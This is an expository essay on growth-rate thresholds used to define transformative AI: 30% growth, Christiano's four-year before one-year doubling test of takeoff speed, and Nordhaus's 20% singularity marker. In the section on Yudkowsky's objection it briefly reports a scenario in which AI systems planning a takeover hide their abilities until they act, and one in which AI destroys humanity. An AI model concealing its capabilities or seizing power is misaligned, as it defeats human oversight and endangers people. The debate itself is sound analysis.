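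The choice between ratios and differences also affects forecasts. Davidson built a simple model that projects growth by drawing at random from past changes in the growth rate, expressed as ratios. He acknowledged in a note that he could have used differences instead, and that ratios made explosive growth arrive much sooner. He chose ratios by analogy with Roodman's model, in which each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about the same amount. Ratios are therefore a natural measure for anyone who already accepts that kind of model, and Jones's objection is strongest for people who don't.

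Another reason to use percentage points is that some of the disruption caused by growth depends on its absolute speed. Jones pointed out that doubling productivity every two and a half years would almost certainly mean replacing most equipment with something new. The move from horses to aircraft, for example, meant building many airports and left few stables. At 30% growth, even larger changes would have to happen very quickly, and people who owned the old equipment or had the old skills would try to block them. When growth rose from 0.3% to 3%, output still took more than 20 years to double, which is long enough for many machines to wear out and many workers to retire, but another tenfold rise would not leave that much time.

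Davidson answered that much of the growth might not need new infrastructure. If AI let everyone consume what people spending $1 million a year consume now, average income would rise a hundredfold from about $10,000, equivalent to about 18 years of 30% growth. Jones thought this was a different argument, about poor countries and poor people catching up. Corruption, conflict and weak property rights hold many countries back, and Jones had seen no account of how AI would solve those problems.

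### Whether growth models have a boundary at 30%

The important boundaries in the models Davidson examined are not at 30% annual growth. A 30% threshold would have a stronger basis if economies behaved differently above it.

AI could speed up growth by letting investment enlarge the workforce. Today, extra laptops are of little use once every worker has a good one. If AI systems could do the workers' jobs, companies could invest in both computers and the AI systems to use them, then reinvest the extra output in more of both. The AI systems could also do research, which would make the equipment more productive.

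In many models, explosive growth depends on how easily capital (machines, buildings and software) can replace labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. With a fixed number of workers, output can rise without limit as machines accumulate if the elasticity is above one, but not if it is below one. Some models instead have a threshold for capital's share of income. In one version, growth starts to accelerate without limit once that share passes 75% in both production and research, compared with about 40% now.

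These are real boundaries, because growth can be steady on one side and accelerating on the other. But an economy could cross one while growing by 4% a year. Its growth rate would then rise past 10%, 20% and 30%, but the equations would not change at 30%.

In other models growth rises to a new steady rate, which may be above or below Davidson's threshold. The economist Robin Hanson found that full automation could raise growth from 4.3% to 45% a year. In a more cautious model that includes a fixed supply of land, Davidson showed that full automation could make output grow nine times as fast as technology improves the productivity of capital. The same mechanism would therefore produce growth of 18% a year, below the threshold, if that productivity rose by 2% a year, and explosive growth of 36% if it rose by 4%.

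Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked out how cheap AI labour would have to be for growth to exceed 30%. Their model assumes no technological progress at all, so growth comes only from building more AI workers and equipment. The condition is:

cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. The cost covers the computing and electricity for an AI system that does as much work as one person. If the economy saves 20% of its output, the limit is about $15,000 per worker, close to Erdil and Besiroglu's rough estimate of the actual cost.

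The same model gives the highest affordable cost for other growth rates, because that cost is proportional to (s ÷ growth rate)^(10/7). With 20% saving, it is about $27,000 for growth of 20% and about $10,000 for growth of 40%. Growth rises continuously as AI labour gets cheaper, and Erdil and Besiroglu chose to calculate the cost for 30%.

When bottlenecks limit the gains from AI, whether growth reaches 30% a year depends on how large those gains are and how quickly they arrive. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person might rise by only 50%, because the other half would limit output. Davidson used a different standard estimate of how well tasks can substitute for one another and got a fourfold rise. If that rise took five years, output would grow by about 32% a year, which counts as explosive under the simple definition. If the same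 rise took ten years, growth would be about 15% a year.

### Later uses of the figure

Erdil and Besiroglu defined explosive growth as growth an order of magnitude faster than is typical in today's frontier economies, the richest and most technologically advanced ones. Specifically, real GWP in a year must exceed 130% of its maximum in all previous years. Like the Forecasting Research Institute's 115% rule, this excludes recoveries from disasters. The figures must also include new kinds of products and come from statistical agencies working under conditions at least as good as those in today's frontier economies.

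The general description, a tenfold increase in growth, does not quite match the precise test of 30% a year. Davidson put growth in income per person at the frontier at about 2% a year, and the IMF forecasts total growth of 1.7% for advanced economies in 2026. Ten times these rates would be 17–20%. A tenfold increase reaches 30% only if it starts from world growth of about 3%. Erdil and Besiroglu noted that their definition was consistent with Davidson's and likened the acceleration to that of the Industrial Revolution, as Cotra had. They added a more careful way to measure 30% growth, but no new reason for choosing 30%.

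Erdil and Besiroglu's test is also easier to pass than the one behind Davidson's probability. A single year of 31% growth would meet it, while Davidson's appendix requires per-person growth above 30% for more than ten years. The two works' forecasts of "explosive growth" therefore cannot be compared directly, even though both use the same percentage.

Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, later built a model that simulates whole paths of growth. *GATE* (2025) combines models of how computing power improves AI, which tasks AI automates, and how the economy grows. It includes the costs of adjusting to rapid investment, which are relevant to Jones's worry about replacing equipment. Users can change the assumptions and see how output responds. The model can show when growth would pass 30% or any other rate under given assumptions, so it does not need a threshold or provide a reason to choose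 one.

Some writers call growth "explosive" without tying the word to a particular rate. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) compared five scenarios for world output per person up to 2050, from human extinction to an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves itself. They described the highest estimates in the literature as "explosive" or super-exponential growth. Growth is super-exponential if its rate rises over time, whatever that rate is. Growth that rose steadily from 3% to 8% a year would be super-exponential but far below Davidson's threshold. Constant growth of 35% a year would pass the threshold without being super-exponential.

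## A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling: Christiano's test of takeoff speed

In February 2018, before Cotra and Davidson each chose a rate of growth, Paul Christiano published *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay proposing a test based on which of two growth rates the world economy reaches first. The essay is about how abruptly AI will go from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. AI researchers call this change "takeoff", and they had long argued about whether it would be slow or fast without agreeing on what either word meant.

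### The criterion

By Christiano's test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. He expected the slow pattern to hold at other speeds too, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and so on.

In symbols, let Y(t) be world output at time t, and let s be the start of the first one-year interval over which output doubles. Takeoff is slow if there is some time t for which

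Y(t + 4) ≥ 2 × Y(t) and t + 4 ≤ s.

Much of what Christiano calls a slow takeoff would be moderate for the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose categories AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) contrasts with Christiano's test. For Bostrom, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Even a slow takeoff by Christiano's test includes a four-year doubling, which requires growth about six times as fast as today's.

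Christiano wanted to know what the world would look like just before the arrival of AI that doubled world output in a year, and he used the order of the doublings to measure this. His test does not define transformative AI, because such AI would far exceed Cotra's threshold of 20–30% growth whether or not a four-year doubling came first.

### Why output, and why complete intervals

Christiano picked output because he thought faster growth would be a good indicator of the other consequences of very powerful AI, including large military advantages. He predicted that weaker AI would raise world growth to perhaps 50% a year before AI could raise it to 100%, and that the two would be years apart, not months or decades. Two years of 50% growth multiply output by 2.25, which is enough to complete a four-year doubling.

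Christiano reasoned that a worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody usually builds it first, and that a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. He thought this argument had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Takeoff speed affects how people should prepare. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains that a slow takeoff would make the danger obvious while there was still time to test weaker systems and involve governments. A fast one would give little warning, so researchers would need safety methods ready before they had comparable AI to try them on.

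The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval starts, because otherwise every one-year doubling would count as a slow takeoff. Suppose output stays at 100 for three years and jumps to 200 in the fourth. Output has doubled in one year, but also over the whole four years. If overlapping intervals counted, this would be a slow takeoff even though output didn't grow at all before the jump.

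Growth doesn't have to be steady during the four years. Three years of 3% annual growth followed by one year of 84% growth slightly more than doubles output. If output doubles again in the fifth year, takeoff counts as slow, even though growth was normal until two years before the end. The companion test rules this case out by requiring an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. Output more than triples over the last two years, but it grew by only 27% in the eight years before them.

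### The one-year doubling as a date

Some forecasters have used the one-year doubling by itself to date the arrival of transformative AI. Daniel Kokotajlo mentions this rule in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* as a prominent alternative to Cotra's definition, but considers hers much better. He thinks the date that matters for AI risk is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, and that this could come years before growth speeds up.

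The one-year rule also gives much later dates than Cotra's threshold. It requires growth of 100% a year, more than three times the top of her range, and that growth must actually happen, which her definition does not require. In a slow takeoff, the four-year doubling starts at least four years before the one-year doubling. Two forecasters who expect the same path for world output could therefore date transformative AI four or more years apart if one uses the start of the four-year doubling and the other uses the start of the one-year doubling.

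### Why the ratio is four

Any such test needs a ratio between the two doubling times, and some ratios are clearly unsuitable. The world economy already doubles about every 25 years, so a ratio of 25 would guarantee the slow outcome before AI had any effect. A ratio of two would require average growth of 41% a year for two years before the one-year doubling, and people living through that would feel they had plenty of warning.

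Many ratios between these would work. A ratio of three would require output to grow by an average of 26% a year for three years, while a ratio of six would require 12% a year for six years. If growth stays around 15% a year before it takes off, the takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's ratio of four but slow under a ratio of six.

In a later discussion, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30% and said he had chosen four years roughly so that a fast takeoff would be more abrupt than any plausible historical acceleration of growth. Another participant pointed out that AI Impacts had found two apparent precedents, and Christiano agreed that his description had been wrong. He said he didn't remember exactly how he had chosen the number. He had probably looked at the same historical data, he said, and so had not designed the test to be much more abrupt than anything in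 it.

He then changed the description, saying the threshold was meant to be faster than historical precedent, but probably similar to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times. He still suspected that later revisions to the data would make the early accelerations look less sharp, but accepted that a factor of four wouldn't look very strange even after those revisions.

### The historical precedents

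AI Impacts, a project that gathers historical evidence relevant to the future of AI, examined whether a takeoff faster than Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be unprecedented. It used estimates of gross world product from Wikipedia, most of which came from DeLong's 1998 series. For each date, it calculated how long output had taken to double. It then checked whether any doubling completed before that one began had taken at most four times as long.

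| Period | Time output took to double | Earlier doubling needed for a slow takeoff | What AI Impacts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000–3000 BC | 1,000 years | within 4,000 years | none |
| 10,000–4000 BC | 6,000 years | within 24,000 years | probably none |
| 1300–1600 | 300 years | within 1,200 years | one, ending by 1200 |

The case of 10,000–4000 BC is less certain because there are few earlier estimates. AI Impacts noted that towards the end of the preceding period, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, a third of the $1.8 billion needed for a doubling. At that pace, a doubling would take about 45,000 years, well over the limit of 24,000. The acceleration appears to coincide with the start of farming around 9000 BC.

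The years after 1300 are nearly a third precedent. Output had not doubled in the 1,200 years up to 1300, although it had doubled within the 1,200 years up to 1200. Output fell between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was recovery, and AI Impacts thought this might be a different kind of case.

These findings depend on the early data that Garfinkel criticised, which are mostly population estimates combined with an assumption that output per person hardly changed. The estimates for this period are often a thousand years or more apart, so nobody can tell when a doubling began within such a gap. AI Impacts noted in May 2020 that its spreadsheet was temporarily wrong.

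The Industrial Revolution is not on the list, so by Christiano's test it was a slow takeoff. This result rests on much better data. A fast AI takeoff would be more abrupt, relative to what came before it, than anything in the past 5,000 years, though perhaps not more abrupt than the change brought by farming. This gives the ratio of four some meaning, though not the one Christiano first gave it. Growth that accelerated smoothly at its long-run historical pace would also count as a slow takeoff, so a fast takeoff would break with the long-run trend too.

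### If AI output triples every year

The test can indicate a fast takeoff even when AI improves steadily. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts very small and grows very fast, it hardly affects total output until it is about to overtake the rest. World output could then seem to jump even though technological progress was gradual.

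Christiano replied with a worked example. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is simply AI output plus human output, and suppose AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 1, the years around the takeoff look like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 1.012 | – |
| 1 | 0.037 | 1.037 | 2.4% |
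| 2 | 0.111 | 1.111 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 0.333 | 1.333 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output first doubles within a single year in year 5, when AI output grows from equal to human output to three times human output. Over the previous four years, total output grows from 1.012 to 2. This 1.98-fold increase is just short of a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast.

But human output would normally be growing too. If it grows by 3% a year and reaches 1 in year 4, it was only 0.89 in year 0, and total output has risen about 2.2-fold. Takeoff is now slow, as Christiano said. The growth in human output alone changes the result, because AI progresses identically in both versions. People would have much the same experience of it, with growth climbing sharply in the last two or three years.

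Christiano concluded that the question is roughly whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of three each year. (He attached this to "perfect complements", but the cutoff comes from adding the two outputs together, which is the case of perfect substitutes.) With human output growing by 3% a year, other rates of AI growth give these results:

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the one-year doubling starts, relative to human output | Rise in total output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
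|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.1-fold | slow |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.2-fold | slow |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.7-fold | fast |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.5-fold | fast |

The cutoff in this version is about 3.2. If AI output only doubled each year, total growth would approach 100% a year without reaching it, so there would never be a one-year doubling.

### When people and AI make each other more productive

Perfect substitution between AI and people is the least favourable assumption for a slow takeoff. The two are complements, in Christiano's sense, if they produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, as with a programmer using a coding assistant. When they are complements, AI raises total output while it is still weak, and the slower-growing human contribution limits growth later. Both effects spread the acceleration over more years.

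For example, suppose total output is AI output plus human output plus twice the square root of their product. Human output stays fixed and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling starts when AI output is about 1.7 times human output, and by then total output has quadrupled over the previous four years. This takeoff is clearly slow, although AI output grows at the same rate as in the version that narrowly failed the test.

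If AI and human labor were perfect complements, like trucks and drivers, extra AI would add nothing once every person had enough of it. Output would then grow only as fast as the human contribution, and neither the four-year nor the one-year doubling would occur.

Christiano thought that people and AI complemented each other massively at the time he wrote, and that even modest complementarity would slow takeoff significantly. For example, AI may be able to do short tasks well before it can do long ones, which people would still have to do. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff unambiguously slow. One reader disagreed, believing the complementarity is small enough for forecasters to ignore.

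Some of the other factors Christiano listed also favour a slow takeoff. AI research needs computers and large training runs as well as labour, so doubling the number of researchers would not double its results. Part of AI's rapid growth came from rising investment, which becomes harder to increase once it is very large.

Other factors favour a fast takeoff. Few people work on AI research, but a large share of AI systems might. If half of all AI labour went into improving AI, progress could speed up noticeably once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. The value of AI research would then grow enormously while AI still contributed little to ordinary output. Christiano expected takeoff to be fast on some ways of valuing this research and slow on others.

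Given this, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%. Almost all of it was for futures close to the boundary, like the ones in the example. His probability of a truly sudden leap had kept falling and was below 10%. The higher figure therefore reflects how much of the probability lies near a line whose position he could not fully explain, rather than a move towards the views of people who expect AI to take over in days.

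### AI revenue before takeoff

Christiano thought the biggest question was how much revenue advanced AI would earn before it became transformative. He guessed that this revenue was in the billions of dollars at the time and growing two- to fourfold a year. If it reached tens of trillions first, he thought a slow takeoff was very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the result would depend strongly on how statisticians valued speculative investment in AI.

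At least one company's revenue has since grown faster than that. Participants in a May 2026 discussion, *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $100 million in 2023 and $30 billion in 2026, or growth of about 6.7-fold a year. One of them cited a report that the figure was already close to $45 billion. If all AI output grew 6.7-fold a year and simply added to human output, takeoff would easily count as fast under Christiano's test.

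However, one company's sales are a poor guide to total AI output, and the trend may not last. Gross world product was about $111 trillion, so $45 billion was 0.04% of it. A sceptic in the discussion calculated that six more years at the same pace would take Anthropic's revenue to $2.7 quadrillion, more than 24 times gross world product. The sceptic also cited a leaked company projection of around $150 billion for 2029, which implies growth of about 1.7-fold a year from $30 billion. At that rate, AI output would grow too slowly to produce a one-year doubling in Christiano's additive example.

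Another participant replied that nobody needed to extrapolate so far, because AI systems that were earning $10 trillion a year and still improving quickly would already be strong evidence of transformative AI. This is close to Christiano's slow scenario, in which AI becomes a visibly large part of the economy before it becomes overwhelming.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless its makers learn to control it, thinks economic growth may never speed up before the decisive change. In his central scenario, the world economy grows about 5% a year until AI destroys humanity within seconds. Growth never reaches 30%, let alone 3,000%, because nobody is left to produce or measure output.

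This leaves Christiano's test without an obvious answer, since no statistics may ever show a one-year doubling. Yudkowsky was willing to predict a fast takeoff if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as doubling world output. Alexander similarly allows for GDP as AI systems might measure it after wiping out humanity.

Yudkowsky had several reasons for expecting that no four-year doubling would come first, of which regulation is the most relevant to output. He said that scientists could design a vaccine in a day but approval took much longer, and that many countries restrict the housing and migration that would do most to raise growth. In his view, a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and still be waiting for permission to sell it when its next AI system ended the world.

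Yudkowsky also expected AI to cross sharp thresholds. The chain reaction in a nuclear pile dies down if each neutron leads to 0.999 further neutrons but grows exponentially if each leads to 1.001, although the two piles are almost identical in design. Similarly, an AI system slightly worse than one that can rapidly improve itself might have very little economic effect. Alexander describes another possibility from Yudkowsky's side of the debate, that AI systems planning to take over would hide their abilities, which would keep growth low until they acted.

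Rob Bensinger, in a summary that Yudkowsky endorsed, argued that a slow takeoff requires many conditions to hold at once. Developers must find AI powerful enough to double the world economy but not to lead to superintelligence within four years. Companies must want to use it across the economy, and governments must let them. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky would put the chance of all this at far less than 30%.

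Christiano answered that a sudden leap also needs an explanation. He argued that if one system could improve itself beyond human control in a day, an earlier system should have been able to do so in a month, and would have taken off first. He expected competing companies to invest trillions of dollars in AI by then, leaving few cheap and decisive improvements to find.

Christiano thought regulation would slow growth in some places but not everywhere. Factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment all had room to expand, and he thought it improbable that every country would refuse to build them. He did allow one way that takeoff could be sudden, which was if people refused for some time to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds after AI's abilities had built up.

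Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for an earlier sign that could resolve their disagreement. Christiano suggested a year of 10% growth in world output before any catastrophe, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky agreed that this would look like the start of Christiano's scenario if AI had clearly caused it, but he wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. The bet would have been awkward to settle because Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended.

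Kokotajlo gave a historical parallel that supports part of Yudkowsky's objection. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and controlled ports along the coasts of Africa and Asia, and other societies could do little to reverse this. World growth did not pick up much until around 1850. A decisive shift in power can evidently come well before output accelerates, although this shift took centuries, so people had plenty of time to notice it.

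Christiano was not persuaded when the two discussed it. He still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return, partly because companies could develop and deploy AI products in much less time than earlier technologies had taken. They disagree about how long it takes to put AI to use compared with how long it takes to build something far better, and past revolutions offer little evidence on that.

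### Which outcome people now expect

By 2025, several participants in the debate thought a fast takeoff, as Christiano's test defines it, had become more likely. AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without any visible effect on world output. One participant said they would be surprised if the world economy doubled at all before AI completely removed people from the process and growth became much faster.

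Short timelines to powerful AI also leave less time for a slow takeoff. If the first one-year doubling started in January 2031, a slow takeoff would require a four-year doubling to start by January 2027. If output grew by 3.4% in 2027, as the IMF forecasts, it would then have to grow by an average of about 25% a year from 2028 to 2030. Anyone who expects superintelligence around 2030, and a one-year doubling soon after, must therefore expect either extraordinary growth almost immediately or a fast takeoff.

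Others thought the world was already in the early stages of a slow takeoff, because AI was speeding up programming and attracting enormous investment while still well short of superintelligence. A sceptic replied that takeoff in Christiano's sense had not started, because world output had not yet doubled unusually fast and AI had had no discernible effect on it. The sceptic concluded that the calm so far was not evidence that takeoff would be slow.

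Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, have also been divided. Its question *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) copies Christiano's wording, and in April 2025 the 221 people who had answered it gave a slow takeoff a 57% chance. The site's users later put the chance of an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling at 61%, though only 45 people had answered that question.

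WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked forecasters whether any four-year doubling would happen before 2050. The 92 respondents gave this a 43% chance. A slow takeoff requires a four-year doubling, so with the same deadline its chance could not be higher than 43%. The 57% forecast for a slow takeoff makes more sense as the chance that takeoff will be slow if it happens, or as a forecast with no deadline, but the two groups may also have disagreed.

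## Twenty per cent a year: Nordhaus's marker for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize, chose a number close to Cotra's 20–30% five years before she did. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he examined the idea, popular with some computer scientists, that progress in computing would cause an economic singularity, which he considered reached once growth passed 20% a year. He kept that definition in a 2017 revision, and a journal published the final version in 2021.

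Nordhaus tested the idea on US data, so his marker applies to one national economy rather than to GWP. Twenty per cent a year is roughly ten times recent growth in advanced economies, but he didn't present it as a multiple of anything or compare it with the Industrial Revolution.

### A model in which capital replaces labour

The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Nordhaus pointed out that this need not do much for the economy as a whole, because people also need food and other things that computers can't supply. The effect depends on how easily information can replace everything else.

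Shoppers may move their spending towards goods that are quickly getting cheaper. Economic growth would then rise towards the growth rate of the fastest-improving industry, but no further. In US data since 1929, however, the goods with the fastest-falling prices lost a little of their share of spending, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Growth can rise without limit only if the substitution happens in production. Nordhaus used a standard growth model in which all technological progress makes capital more productive:

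Y = F(A × K, L)

Here Y is output, K is the stock of information capital (computers, software and the like), and L is labour, with which he lumped all other inputs. A is the productivity of capital, and it grows at a constant rate h. People invest a constant share s of output, while a share δ of the capital wears out each year. Output then grows at the rate

g = α × (h + sY/K − δ) + (1 − α) × n,

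where n is the growth rate of labour and α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Under perfect competition, α is also capital's share of national income.

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour determines how capital's share, α, changes as capital improves. If the elasticity is exactly one, α stays constant and growth settles at a steady rate. If it is below one, α shrinks towards zero and output per person eventually stops growing. If it is above one, firms respond to better capital by using so much more of it that α rises towards 100%.

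In that last case, labour stops limiting production and output becomes proportional to A × K. Output per unit of capital (Y/K) then rises at the same rate as A, and growth tends to

**g = h + s(Y/K) − δ, where s(Y/K) itself rises at rate h.**

Better capital produces more output, people invest part of that output in more capital, and the new capital is better still. The economist Robin Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

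Nobody knows whether the real elasticity is above one. The studies that Nordhaus reviewed ranged from about 0.7 to 1.25. His own estimate for US business from 1948 to 2014 was 1.08, but it fell to 0.66 when he allowed for a steady bias in technology towards capital or labour. He wrote that "the data speak softly if at all" on this question. At 0.66, his model would never produce a singularity, however fast computers improved. Hanson thought the best estimates were below one.

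### Where the 20% comes in

Nordhaus ran a simulation to check that the result was not a mistake or relevant only to "distant millennia". He held labour constant, had capital productivity improve by 10% a year, and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years; the chart's scale stopped at 200% a year.

The 20% figure comes from an earlier part of the same curve. Nordhaus observed that the acceleration becomes "quite apparent" when capital's share of income passes 80% and growth crosses 20%. He gave no argument for choosing 20% over 15% or 30%, and nothing in the equations changes at that rate.

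Nordhaus had to choose some rate because his model has no natural moment to call the singularity. Growth keeps rising, but output is finite at every date. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a more literal singularity, in which output becomes infinite within a finite time. Its economy accumulates data as well as capital, whereas Nordhaus assumes that capital productivity grows exponentially. The date at which output becomes infinite can serve as the marker in such a model, though an economy would hit physical limits before reaching it.

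The 20% marker also comes well before the singularity as Nordhaus first describes it, the point where superintelligent computers make humans economically superfluous. When capital's share is 80%, workers still earn a fifth of national income. With an elasticity of 1.25 and constant labour, wages in his model grow at four-fifths the rate of output, so they would be rising by 16% a year and doubling in under five years.

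### Why 20% or 30% makes little difference here

Under the limiting formula, moving the marker from 20% to 30% would delay the singularity by about seven years. Suppose h is 10% and ignore depreciation. When growth is 20%, half of it comes from h and the other half from s(Y/K). Growth reaches 30% once s(Y/K) has doubled from 10% to 20%. Since this term rises by 10% a year, compounded continuously, that takes

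ln 2 ÷ 0.10 = 6.9 years.

By the same formula, growth of 50% comes 14 years after growth of 20%.

The formula is exact only when capital receives all the income. If capital's share is 80% when growth reaches 20%, labour still slows growth a little. Solving the full model from that point, again without depreciation, gives about nine years.

These short gaps depend on how fast capital improves. The limiting formula gives ten years between 20% and 30% if h is 5%, and 22 years if h is 2%. The choice of marker therefore matters more when capital improves slowly. A hyperbolic growth path, on which output approaches infinity at a fixed date, gives different crossing times.

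A gap of seven or nine years hardly matters for Nordhaus's own forecast, because he gave the date an uncertainty of plus or minus 20 years.

### The projection to 2100

Nordhaus didn't forecast growth directly. He projected capital's share of US income and took the year it would reach 80% as the year growth would reach 20%. Using data up to 2013, he found that the share had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. From a starting share of about 40%, the remaining 40 points would take

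40 ÷ 0.47 = 85 years,

which gives a date of about 2100. He put the uncertainty at plus or minus 20 years, depending on which years of data he used. The 2017 revision gives the same date. (The summary tables in both versions give the wait as 100 years, which would mean about 2115.)

The margin looks too narrow, because starting the trend ten years earlier moves the singularity from 2100 to about 2215. Nordhaus also reported that capital's share had risen by only about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and at that pace the same 40 points would take 200 years. He called such projections "clearly a primitive exercise" and thought his figures probably overstated the rise in capital's share. They counted all income other than employees' compensation as capital income, including rent on housing and the earnings of the self-employed. He also didn't know whether computers had caused the rise.

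Another problem is that an 80% capital share corresponds to 20% growth only with the numbers in Nordhaus's simulation. With constant labour, growth at an 80% share is 0.8 × (h + the growth rate of the capital stock). To get 20% growth when h is 10%, the capital stock must grow by 15% a year. If capital productivity improved by 2% a year and the capital stock grew by 5%, output would grow by less than 6%. Capital's share could therefore reach 80% as projected without growth reaching 20%.

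Nordhaus's other projection used information capital's share of all capital. Information-processing equipment and intellectual property together rose from 4.6% of private fixed assets in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012. If that share kept growing at the same proportional rate, it would pass 80% around 2150, consistent with his estimate of more than a century.

Nordhaus gave no probability that the singularity would come sooner. In a forum discussion of the published article, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant took him to mean that the chance before 2100 was at most about 10%. Another thought such economic evidence supported a figure below 50% but left a meaningful chance of a singularity soon, and objected that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and on strong assumptions about how technology would change.

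### Repeating the tests in 2026

The two projections came from a set of tests that Nordhaus hoped would serve as a "running scoreboard". In the first version, five of the seven tests were negative. By 2017 he had dropped the tests of consumer spending, capital prices and wages, and added one for the elasticity of substitution and one for productivity gains that official statistics might miss. Four of the six tests were then negative or ambiguous. Productivity growth was the clearest failure, since it had peaked in the 1950s and averaged only about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014. In the 2021 article, Nordhaus still concluded, tentatively, that the singularity was not near.

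Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now repeats three of the six tests every month and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of twelve indicators. In July 2026 the lab rated two of them as strong evidence of an economic transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence" overall.

| Test | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
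|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour | ambiguous | dropped: hard to estimate regularly |
| Productivity growth is rising | negative | neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | positive | strong |
| Capital is rising relative to output | negative | dropped: could move either way |
| Information capital's share of capital is rising | positive | one measure strong, two mild |
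| Statistics miss rapid productivity growth | negative | dropped: hard to measure |

The pattern is much the same as in 2017, with capital's share rising and productivity showing no break. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab compares recent values with what it would expect if each indicator's trend had gone flat in 2010, so a share that continues its old climb can earn a "strong" rating. The rating doesn't mean that capital's share is rising faster than Nordhaus assumed, so it gives no reason to bring his date forward.

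The lab had a good reason to drop the test based on the ratio of capital to output. It argued that in an economy driven by capital, each unit of capital would probably produce more and more, so the ratio would fall. Nordhaus's own formula supports this, because growth accelerates in it as output per unit of capital rises. He expected the ratio to rise because he adjusted capital for its improving quality, but even with that adjustment, the ratio levels off in his model as capital becomes dominant.

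Nordhaus and the lab also disagree about interest rates: he wrote that real rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated, while the lab treats a rise as evidence of transformation. The lab's view fits his equations better, since capital that produces more each year should earn a higher return.

Some economists see an improvement in productivity, the test that Nordhaus's data failed most clearly. According to Fortune (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4%. He thought the economy was starting to benefit from earlier investment in AI, but cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. In July his lab's tracker still rated labour productivity as neutral.

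## Lower bars set by economists: three to five times normal productivity growth, and 15% a year

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) also defined transformative AI in terms of productivity, as AI that enables a sustained rise in total factor productivity (TFP) growth to at least three to five times its historical average. Their paper, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, proposes research questions for economists on subjects from income distribution to AI safety.

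### How 30% became three to five times

In a 2024 draft of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal started from Karnofsky's definition and listed several markers others had proposed. One was output growth of 30% a year, which they credited to Open Philanthropy. Another was AI that could do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. They saw a problem with counting tasks, because machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the work people did in 1800, and people now do other work. They also doubted that any single indicator would have a sharp boundary, and preferred to watch many at once.

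By 2025 they had settled on one threshold, which applies to productivity growth instead of output growth. Even when converted into output growth, it is much lower than 30%.

The technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger quotes the explanation that accompanies the definition. Productivity growth might speed up because AI brings radically new goods or production methods, makes cognitive labour much more abundant, or leads to new kinds of economic organisation. These mechanisms would fit a doubling or a tenfold increase just as well, so they don't explain the choice of three to five times.

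The wording is also ambiguous because it gives the minimum as a range. "At least three to five times" leaves it unclear whether AI that quadrupled TFP growth would qualify. Wladawsky-Berger's summary describes AI increasing growth "by" that multiple, which could even mean four to six times the old rate. The natural reading is three to five times the old rate, with three as the lowest figure that could count.

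### What counts as total factor productivity

A bakery that buys a second oven and hires a second baker can sell twice as much bread without becoming more productive. If a better method lets one baker with one oven make 10% more bread, the bakery's TFP has risen by 10%. Labour productivity is a simpler measure, which the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) defines as GDP per hour of labour. It rises when workers get more equipment, even if they use it no better than before.

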